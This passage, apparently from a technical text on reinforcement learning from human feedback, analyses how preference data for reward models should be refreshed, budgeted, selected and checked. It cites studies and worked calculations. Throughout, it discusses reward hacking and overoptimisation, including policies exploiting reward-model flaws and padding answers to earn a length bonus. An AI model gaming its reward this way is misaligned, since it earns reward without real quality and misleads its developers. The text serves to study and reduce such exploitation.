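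Meta followed a similar routine for *Llama 2* (2023). It collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new pairs from the latest models before each round of policy training. According to the report, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without this new data. Meta also kept the public preference datasets it had started with. They didn't seem to harm the reward model, and the team thought they might help prevent reward hacking, but the report doesn't test this.

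Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models on a growing collection of preference data and measured each model's accuracy on every batch. The table shows the results for pairs drawn from stored conversations.

| Newest batch in training data | September 2024 pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
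|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model scored 55% to 62% on later batches, not far above chance, and its successors scored over 70% after training on those batches. Adding new data did not make them noticeably worse on old batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing the labelling guidelines as little as possible.

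The table is strong evidence that a reward model for this product needed new data, but weaker evidence that policy changes were the reason. If policy changes were the reason, the September model should do worse on December's pairs than on October's, but it doesn't. Each batch also included new user conversations, and the product gained features such as image generation during this period.

Practice still varies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward model. But *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model and collects no new labels. The policy generates new responses at every step, but the recipe doesn't use them to update the reward model.

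### Four rounds of simulated feedback

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most thorough test of the loop. It used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

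They ran four rounds and repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds. To compare ways of combining the data, they restarted the policy from the same initial model in every round, so that it couldn't carry over habits learned from an earlier reward model. Their KL penalty was very weak (λ = 0.0001), which let policies move more than 200 nats from the start.

| Reward model's training data | Pairs | Gold reward |
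|---|---|---|
| Round 1: starting policy's responses | 1,000 | Falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4: newest responses only | 1,000 | Stays positive even at high KL |
| Round 4: equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than newest only |
| Round 4: all rounds concatenated | 4,000 | Best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |

Concatenation was already ahead in the second round. Most methods gained little after three rounds. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image generation, where repeated updates improved the reward model by less and less.

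Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. To detect it, Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards as well as their averages. The two distributions diverged at high KL in every round, most rapidly in the first. New pairs therefore let the policy move further before the reward model failed, but they didn't make it safe to optimise without limit.

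When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the models from all rounds worked less well than pooling their data. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest of their scores worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. Larger reward models might close the gap completely, but the experiment didn't test any.

### More pairs or fresher pairs

By the fourth round, concatenation gives the reward model responses from four versions of the policy and four times as many pairs. The constant-sized mixture includes the same four versions without the extra pairs, and it barely beat using the newest data alone. Most of concatenation's advantage therefore probably comes from the extra pairs, and Wolf and colleagues connect it to the known benefits of larger datasets.

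The amount of data may have mattered more than usual here because the datasets were so small. Only concatenation gave the reward models more than 1,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance, though that threshold may differ for these models.

Concatenation requires no extra labelling. All three methods collect 4,000 labels over four rounds, but the other two leave three-quarters of them out of the final reward model. Concatenation only adds computing time, so it is the sensible default for a developer even if variety contributes nothing to its success.

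Another comparison in the same experiment isolates the benefit of fresh responses. The first-round reward model and the fourth-round model trained only on the newest data each had 1,000 pairs, and each was then used to train a policy from the same starting point. They differed mainly in which policy had written the responses, and gold reward collapsed at high KL only with the first-round model. This is good evidence that fresh responses reduce overoptimisation, although the newest-only set-up had just four seeds.

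To find out whether the older responses help beyond adding more data, researchers would need to compare the concatenated data with 4,000 pairs from the latest policy alone. A comparison with 4,000 pairs from the starting policy would show how much a developer gains by collecting labels in rounds.

Anthropic's researchers had run a version of the second comparison in 2022. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on the same number, split evenly between the starting model, best-of-N sampling and the later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed data, so the benefit didn't come from volume. But the prompts differed too, because the crowdworkers wrote new ones as they chatted, and each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's data. The researchers also thought the quality of their crowdworkers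 had probably improved over time. The result supports collecting data in rounds, but the difference in responses may not explain all of the improvement.

Repeated prompts made little difference in the simulation. Wolf and colleagues' algorithm uses the same prompts in every round, so a constant-sized mixture can include some prompts several times and miss others. If it takes 250 of the 1,000 pairs from each of four rounds at random, each prompt has a 0.75⁴, or 32%, chance of being left out, and the mixture covers about 680 prompts. A version that included every prompt exactly once did only slightly better, mainly between 100 and 250 nats. Prompt coverage may still matter in other settings, because the missing prompts here came from the same source as the others and were probably similar to them.

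### The policy's own responses or other models'

All of Wolf and colleagues' responses came from versions of one policy. Developers must also decide how to weigh such on-policy data against off-policy data, which includes pairs from other models and from earlier versions of the policy. Studies of this choice fall into two easily confused groups. Some train an explicit reward model, while others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use one.

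Ackermann and colleagues worked with explicit reward models and tried to make old pairs serve a new policy without new labels. Their method retrains the reward model and gives each old pair a weight:

w = [π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that generated them. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate get more weight. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages of this training, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model.

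The weighting probably explains only part of the gain. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, after which a pair that had become a million times as likely counted only about 1.4% more. They also changed each stage's KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy. In a separate single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The method requires the probability the original policy gave each response, so it isn't designed for pairs from a mixture of other models.

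Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider it too expensive to retrain the whole reward model in every round. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, they instead update a small part of it at each training step, using the policy's internal representations of its responses. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat ability, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. The method needs no new labels because it treats the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest for a prompt as the preferred and rejected ones. But if the reward model has scored a bad response highest, the update will reinforce the mistake. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts an explicit reward model to the policy's current responses during training, and reports faster training and better results on the true reward.

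For DPO, the best source of responses seems to depend on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's responses, which came from a pool of models, or each model's own. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

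| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Pool's responses | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Pool's responses twice | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Pool's responses, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama did better with its own responses from the start and reached 44.5% after two rounds of them. Zephyr's own responses were much more useful after it had first trained on the pool's. Phi-2 never did well with its own responses, though its scores changed too little to support a firm conclusion. Sun and colleagues suggest that models benefit first from diverse responses and later from high-quality ones. Quality could also explain the early benefit of the pool's responses, because UltraFeedback's pool includes responses from GPT-4, which are far better than an untrained Zephyr's.

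There is also a theoretical case for repeated rounds of DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, a training step does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair, so a policy that handles such responses badly will continue to do so. In real language models, training on one response also affects similar ones, as the paper's experiments showed.

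*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the source of responses as a setting to tune and tries six combinations for each training method. In several cases, DPO did better with two random responses from the model than with the best and worst of six, so a larger gap in quality within a pair did not always help.

The DPO results may not hold for explicit reward models. A model trained with DPO learns what to write from the stored pairs, so a weak model that sees only its own poor responses has little to imitate. A reward model only has to judge responses, and pairs of poor ones may be the right training data if the policy will write more like them. Zephyr's results are therefore a good reason to start a weak policy on other models' responses, but weak evidence about what to train its reward model on.

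Some evidence from explicit reward models supports using a mixture. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model on pairs comparing the new policy's responses with the previous policy's. Using only these pairs made the reward model slightly worse but had less effect on the policy.

### When to refresh and what to keep

The most direct way to check whether a reward model is out of date is to label a small batch of response pairs from the current policy and measure how accurately the model ranks them. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 72% to 57% like the one in Nie and colleagues' data. Detecting a fall of 5 points reliably would take about 1,000 pairs.

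Accuracy can be lower on new responses because the reward model's training data are out of date or because good responses are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model in the 2022 project was trained on all three kinds of data, but its accuracy was 74% on the starting model's responses, 70% on those from best-of-N and 67% on those from later policies. A developer can separate the two explanations by retraining the reward model with half of the new batch and testing the old and new versions on the other half. If retraining barely improves accuracy, the pairs are probably hard to tell apart.

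Nie and colleagues track how often the reward model prefers the new policy to the previous one, a warning sign that is easier to measure. For their twelfth version, this win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic, and one of their measures of user engagement fell by 2.9%. They now keep the win rate below 65% and aim for 60%. The exact limit is based largely on one failed release, but a sudden rise in one win rate while another falls is a good reason to stop and collect labels.

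Refreshing too early is better than waiting until the policy has failed. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, overoptimised policies did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who finds serious overoptimisation should keep the labelled responses but go back to an earlier checkpoint. Retraining very often can also worsen results. Ackermann and colleagues did better when they retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples than when they retrained it every 25,000, probably because part of their algorithm had to start learning again after each change.

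Old pairs are worth keeping as long as the labelling standards haven't changed. If the full collection becomes too expensive to train on, an equal sample from every round is a reasonable fallback. The developer should hold out some pairs from each round to check whether a new reward model has become worse at judging earlier kinds of response.

Some new pairs should contain two responses from the same checkpoint. If every new pair compares a new checkpoint with an old one, the reward model can learn to score responses by which checkpoint wrote them rather than by their quality. The same problem can arise when pairs mix strong and weak models.

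Fresh samples also can't train a reward model to recognise good responses that the policy never writes. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy. Crowdworkers had been picking the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Sampling more from those policies would mostly have produced more of the same advice. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead. A developer could also add responses from people or other models for the affected prompts.

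## Spending a fixed labelling budget

Human labels are often the most expensive part of a preference dataset. A developer can spend the labelling budget on more prompts, more responses to each prompt, several labels for each pair, or more careful labelling at a higher price per label. The choice matters because just buying more labels improves the result little. By Aouad and colleagues' law, the best attainable gold reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

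### Three allocations of 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels, where each label is one person's choice between two responses. The prompts come from the log of 20 intents described earlier, in proportion to use, so each of the 17 rare intents accounts for 0.5% of them. In a typical pair, the better response scores one point higher, and a labeller picks it 73% of the time.

| | One pair per prompt | Five responses per prompt, all pairs | One pair per prompt, five labels |
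|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Responses | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Different pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Independent score gaps | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Prompts for each rare intent | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that a pair's majority label is right | 73% | 73% | 87% |

Five responses form ten pairs, but only four of the ten gaps between their scores are independent. Four gaps that link all five responses are enough to calculate the other six.

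Labelling one pair for each of 10,000 prompts covers the most kinds of request. The reward model cannot identify individual labelling mistakes, but it can reduce their effect by averaging over similar pairs. Those pairs also show whether a preference holds for other requests. However, each prompt provides only one contrast, and the two responses may hardly differ.

Comparing five responses to each prompt gives more contrasts. It also resembles policy training, where the reward model often has to rank several responses to one prompt. But each rare intent gets only five prompts, and the reward model could easily overfit to quirks of those five.

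Five labels per pair show only roughly how much labellers agree. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels it takes to estimate, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, the share of people who prefer a response. It takes 81 labels if the true share is 70%, and 97 if people are evenly split. At 81 labels per pair, the whole budget would cover 123 pairs.

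None of these plans corrects a mistake that labellers share, such as favouring confident answers, because that requires better labels. Suppose that looking up facts and running code raises a labeller's accuracy on the same pairs from 73% to 85%. The majority of three ordinary labels is right 82% of the time, so one careful label at three times the price is better than three ordinary labels on the same pair, even without counting the shared mistakes it corrects. Whether it is also better than labelling three new prompts depends on how much those prompts differ from the ones already in the dataset.

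Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested the trade-off between covering more prompts and scoring more responses to each. They fixed the total number of responses that a simulated labeller could score, then paired the best and worst responses to each prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO and used another reward model to compare its responses with those of the starting model.

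| Responses scored per prompt | Share of prompts used | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 57.1% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% |
| 8 | 1/4 | 58.0% |
| 128 | 1/64 | 52.9% |

Cutting half or three-quarters of the prompts to get clearer contrasts between responses did no harm, but cutting nearly all of them erased most of the benefit. The experiment overstates the disadvantage of scoring many responses per prompt, because each prompt yields only one training pair even when the labeller scores 128 responses. It also didn't include training a reward model.

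### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating a response usually costs much less than labelling it, so a developer can generate many responses to each prompt and choose two worth labelling.

Jinnai and Honda's method chooses two responses that are typical of the whole set but unlike each other. It picks the pair that maximises

s(y₁) + s(y₂) − λ u(y₁, y₂)

where u is the similarity in meaning between two responses, s is a response's average similarity to all the others, and λ here sets the weight on diversity. With λ = 1, the trained model's win rate was 60.3%, compared with 57.1% for random pairs and the same number of labels. With λ = 0, which selects the two most typical responses, it fell to 55.3%. The gain therefore depended on the contrast between the responses. For a reward model, though, the preference for typical responses is a drawback. The responses that a policy later exploits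 may be ones that the starting model rarely writes, and this rule would tend to leave them out.

#### Best-of-N pairs

Another common method samples N responses and pairs the best with a random one or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. The cleanest case is one in which the rejected response is a separate random sample and any individual response is rare. With plentiful data, the learned score is then approximately

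r(x, y) = (N − 1) log F(x, y) + a constant for each prompt

where F is the fraction of the model's responses that are no better than y. The ranking is correct for any N, but the gaps grow with N. A response at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 points above one at the 50th when N = 2, and 8.8 points above it when N = 16. People's preferences are the same in both cases. A developer who raises N from 2 to 16 without changing the KL penalty would, in effect, be dividing the penalty by 15.

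A larger N makes each comparison clearer but narrows the range of comparisons. Both responses in a best-versus-random pair fall below the median only if all N samples do, which happens with probability 1/2ᴺ. Among 10,000 pairs, about 2,500 would compare two below-median responses at N = 2 and 625 at N = 4. At N = 16 there would probably be none. The reward model would then have little direct evidence about which of two poor answers is worse, and it needs that evidence when a weak policy starts training.

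Pukdee and colleagues tested this with responses from Llama 3.1 8B to UltraFeedback prompts, using an existing reward model as the labeller. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, so the larger N needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses. On synthetic data, the smaller N eventually gave higher accuracy, by up to 10 percentage points, but this reversal did not occur with real responses.

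Using fewer pairs may not reduce the number of labels, because somebody has to find the best of the 16 responses. Pukdee and colleagues say a knockout tournament takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 here, so 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 needed at N = 2. The method saves money if labellers can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they perhaps can with images, or if a cheap model does most of the sorting.

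On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses in the mix before sampling improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. A developer who discards poor responses to improve a dataset may therefore be removing examples that help a reward model distinguish harmful answers from acceptable ones.

#### Letting the reward model choose

In active learning, the model being trained helps choose its own data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to UltraFeedback prompts from 30 models in 12 families. A group of small neural networks scored each response. The average score was the estimated reward, and the networks' disagreement was the measure of uncertainty. After each batch of labels, the researchers updated the networks and used them to choose the next pairs of responses to label.

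Their DeltaUCB method picks the pair of responses with the largest plausible gap in reward. Suppose responses A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, with margins of error of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The largest plausible gap between A and B is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Between A and C it is 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5, so the method selects A and C for labelling, even though B has the lowest estimate. Their other method, DRTS, randomly draws two sets of plausible rewards for the responses and pairs the highest-scoring response in one set with the lowest-scoring in the other.

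The table compares these methods with some alternatives. The reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and the last column gives the average score on four tests for a model trained with DPO on the same pairs.

| How the pair is chosen | Reward model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 51.4 | 52.9 |
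| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 39.0 | 64.3 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| DRTS | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 62.9 | 62.6 |

DeltaUCB beat random selection by 6.1 points for the reward model, well above the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Their best-known result, that one-sixth of the labels is enough, applies only to DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, a third fewer, to match 60,000 pairs without active selection. Random selection still did fairly well, and they conclude that diversity matters more for reward models than a large gap in quality.

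The pairs from two Qwen models support that conclusion. They produced the best DPO model and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to the pairs' lack of diversity. Another likely reason is that the reward model learned to recognise which model wrote each response, since the larger model's response is preferred in every pair.

DeltaUCB should also help against reward hacking, because it tends to request labels for responses that the reward model is unsure about but might rate very highly. But the experiment didn't train a policy against the resulting reward models. It also used a language model as the judge, and it generated all 30 responses to every prompt, so the savings apply only to labels.

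#### Comparing answers to different prompts

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) picked two random prompts instead of one, took one answer to each, and had a simulated labeller decide which answer was better for its own prompt.

Comparing responses to different prompts can reduce labelling errors, because labellers make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward between two responses is wide. In one of the paper's examples, rewards for a single prompt are normally distributed, and labellers comparing two responses to that prompt are right 67.5% of the time. If average reward varies as much between prompts as reward does within them, comparing across prompts doubles the variance of the gap and raises labellers' accuracy to 72.5%.

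Sun and colleagues trained reward models on either 40,000 comparisons between answers to the same prompt or 40,000 comparisons across prompts, then used them to select the best of 500 responses. Training on comparisons across prompts produced higher gold reward. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality, and it mostly disappeared when those pairs contained the best and worst of ten answers. Two random answers from one model were nearly as close in quality as pairs chosen to be similar, so the gain could be common in practice.

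Comparing answers to different prompts would be harder for people than for the simulated labeller. A person may have no sensible way to decide whether a sonnet is better than an explanation of a tax rule. Some labels will also reflect differences between the prompts, because almost any answer to an easy question may beat almost any answer to a hard one. That information doesn't help policy training that compares only responses to the same prompt. It is therefore safer to compare contrasting answers to one prompt when they are available.

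### Careful labels and automatic filtering

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of label quality. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, then tried to identify the reliable labels.

In the first stage, people who could use search engines, language models and code execution checked a small set of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model and tested it on these verified pairs. For each pair it ranked wrongly, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it ranked correctly with probability p, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.95. A group of language models relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs, concentrated where the reward model was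 weakest.

The second stage used no human labour. A pair could stay without further checks if the reward model agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also filtered the data. In total, 26 million pairs remained.

The 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 but still scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter version of the new model averaged 85.8.

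In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the score, while adding checked pairs kept raising it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Reversing the labels of pairs rejected during checking and putting them back also helped, so many of them had probably been useful comparisons with the wrong label.

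Liu and colleagues also tested what makes human checking effective. They had the same annotators check three similar subsets under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each subset.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
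| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

This is strong evidence for spending more on each label. The extra gain from instructions and tools was 2.8 points, while the subsets differed by at most 0.6. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, and showing the models similar human-verified pairs added another 0.9.

The automatic stage further checks labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions, so an error shared by the reward model and the original labeller can go undetected. If both are biased towards long answers, filtering will preserve that bias across millions of pairs. Benchmarks might not reveal this weakness. Liu and colleagues also report good results from policies trained against their models, but all of these comparisons are based on benchmark accuracy.

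### What 15 million free labels can teach

Internet forums provide free preference labels because users vote on answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how the loss changed as the amount of data grew.

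The loss fell steadily with more data for every size of model on tests of deceptive features, such as answers with inserted errors or fluent answers to the wrong question. The 72-billion-parameter model also improved throughout on questions with a correct answer, but the smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests. More data didn't help models of any size on subjective preferences.

Style explains part of the failure on subjective preferences. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. More data gradually raised the 57% figure without lowering the 82%. As the model relied less on length, it disagreed more with judges who like long answers. But even after the researchers adjusted for style, more data did not improve the loss, and they have no firm explanation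 for this. StackExchange voters may have different preferences from the people who labelled the tests.

Wang and colleagues also compared sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. Average accuracy over five sets of tests was 71.7% for StackExchange, 62.8% for Quora and 62.3% for Reddit. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board averaged 71.6%, so a preference for correct, complete answers evidently carries over from mathematics to other subjects. The source of the votes mattered far more than the range of topics, which is evidence that breadth of topic is not essential.

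However, these tests measured accuracy on fixed pairs, so they don't show whether the mathematics-only model would be easier to exploit. The board also has thousands of human authors, whose answers may vary widely even when the topic doesn't.

Free forum votes and paid labels work well together. With 7,000 paid pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model was 78.9% accurate on one test of deceptive answers when it started from an ordinary language model, and 86.6% accurate when it started from the forum-trained model. With 800,000 paid pairs, the gain was 2.3 points. A developer with 10,000 labels is much closer to the first case, and should probably use votes to teach general quality and save the paid labels for what the product's own users prefer.

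### Clear preferences or close calls

Lin and colleagues argue that a reward model learns better from preferences that are consistently strong than from preferences of diverse strength. A single label doesn't show how strong a preference is, so a response that 95% of people prefer and one that 55% prefer can both appear in the data as the winner. Treating both labels as certain creates a mismatch with the true preferences. Under the paper's assumptions, this mismatch is smallest when preferences are strong on average and vary little in strength.

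They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to measure the score gap between the two responses in each pair, and retrained on the pairs with the largest gaps. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by GPT-4. For the two kinds of subset, it shows the best result across several subset sizes.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
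|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best subsets kept 40% to 60% of the pairs, and filtering more heavily than that generally made the policies worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that heavy filtering teaches the reward model too simple a preference. Filtering barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, even when it improved the policies.

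The experiment doesn't establish that consistency itself helps, because the filter both raised the average gap and reduced its variation. The filter may also have worked by removing wrong labels. When GPT-4 judged a sample again, it agreed with the original label on 83% of the pairs with the largest gaps but on fewer than half of those with the smallest.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, as measured by a model already trained with DPO. They argue that a pair with a wide gap barely changes the model. Across four datasets, their method beat five other ways of choosing the same amount of data, and beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases.

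Qi and colleagues' rule ranks negative gaps below zero, so it first selects the pairs on which the DPO model most strongly contradicts the label. If the model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a label the model contradicts. Such pairs are very valuable if the label is right but harmful if it is wrong. Qi and colleagues used different datasets from Lin and colleagues, and if their labels were more reliable, that could explain why pairs with small gaps were worth keeping.

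A developer can have these pairs relabelled, as Liu and colleagues' pipeline does, rather than accept or discard them all. Relabelling keeps the difficult comparisons and removes mistakes. Discarding the pairs would leave a reward model without close comparisons, which is also the drawback of Haldar and colleagues' filter.

### A small clean set or a broad noisy one

These results raise the objection that a small set of clean labels may beat a broad set of noisy ones. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) offers three measures that help assess it.

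The first, effective sample size, measures how much a reward model's accuracy improves as it is trained on more of a dataset. Doubling the amount of data from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raised accuracy on its own held-out pairs by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference or lowered accuracy. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This comparison probably refers to safety questions, on which SafeRLHF led at every size; HH-RLHF led on reasoning. The result therefore supports choosing data that match the test, rather than small, clean datasets in general.

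Noise invariance measures how much of its accuracy a reward model keeps when some labels are wrong. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that peaks at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that is right only about 55% of the time.

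Label noise shrinks the gaps between scores even when it leaves the ranking unchanged, so accuracy would not reveal the problem. If 90% of people prefer a response, reversing 30% of labels reduces its apparent support to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 points to 0.66. Real improvements then earn less reward, so a policy gains relatively more from exploiting a flaw worth half a point.

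The third measure, information content, is the share of pairs whose two responses differ substantially in meaning. With the amount of data fixed, training on dissimilar pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Larger models may be able to learn from subtler contrasts, so developers using them have less reason to pay for very dissimilar pairs.

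The objection is right about unchecked data, as Liu and colleagues' 12 million useless pairs show. But their successful small set came from more than 40 sources, so it was broad as well as clean. Its success supports checking labels, not narrowing the range of prompts.

Average accuracy can also hide the weaknesses of a narrow set. In the log of 20 intents, the three common ones make up 91.5% of requests. Suppose clean labels on those three alone give a reward model 90% accuracy on them and 50% on the rest, while noisy labels on all 20 give 80% everywhere. The narrow set then gives the higher average accuracy, 86.6% compared with 80%. But its reward model does no better than chance on the other 17 intents, and a policy trained on those requests will learn whatever that model happens to reward.

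A developer who can afford 10,000 labels can get some of both benefits by spending the budget in two steps. The first step could be to collect one label on each of 7,000 varied prompts. The developer would then train a reward model on half of these pairs, test it on the other half, and repeat with the halves swapped. If the models contradict a quarter of the labels, 1,750 pairs are suspect. The remaining money would pay for 1,000 careful checks if each costs three times as much as a normal label. Some of these checks should go to a random sample of the pairs on which the model and the labeller agree, to catch mistakes they share, and the rest to suspect pairs.

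## Breaking shortcuts that varied data leaves in place

Even a dataset with broad coverage and correct labels can teach a reward model to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but isn't what makes a response better. Length can become a shortcut because thorough answers usually take more words than careless ones, so the better response in a pair is often the longer one. Adding pairs from more intents and model families doesn't remove this shortcut if the longer response usually wins in those pairs too.

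### How many contrary pairs it takes

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs from many intents and model families, and the better response is the longer one in 800 of them. From content alone, the reward model can pick the better response 75% of the time, whichever one is longer. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula gives a response log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, for being longer and log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 points, for having content that seems better. The length bonus is larger, so the reward model scores the longer response higher in every pair, even when the shorter one's content seems better.

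The table shows the effect of adding pairs. In contrary pairs, the shorter response is better, and ordinary pairs have the original 80:20 mix.

| Pairs added | Longer response is better | Correlation of length and quality | Bonus for length | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on contrary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.60 | 1.39 | 80% | 0% |
| 9,000 ordinary | 80% | 0.60 | 1.39 | 80% | 0% |
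| 100 contrary | 73% | 0.45 | 0.98 | 75% | 75% |
| 300 contrary | 62% | 0.23 | 0.47 | 75% | 75% |
| 600 contrary | 50% | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Nine thousand more ordinary pairs only make the estimate of the length bonus more precise. Variety may even strengthen this shortcut, because length helps with every intent, whereas a feature like citing case law helps with only one.

A hundred contrary pairs are enough for content to decide the ranking. But accuracy on ordinary pairs falls from 80% to 75%, so a developer relying on a benchmark with the same bias would reject the improvement. Accuracy also doesn't reveal the difference between adding 100 contrary pairs and adding 600, even though with 100 a policy can still gain 0.98 points by padding its answers.

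Real datasets have this bias despite their breadth. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The preferred response was longer in about 60% of pairs, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.41 points by the same formula.

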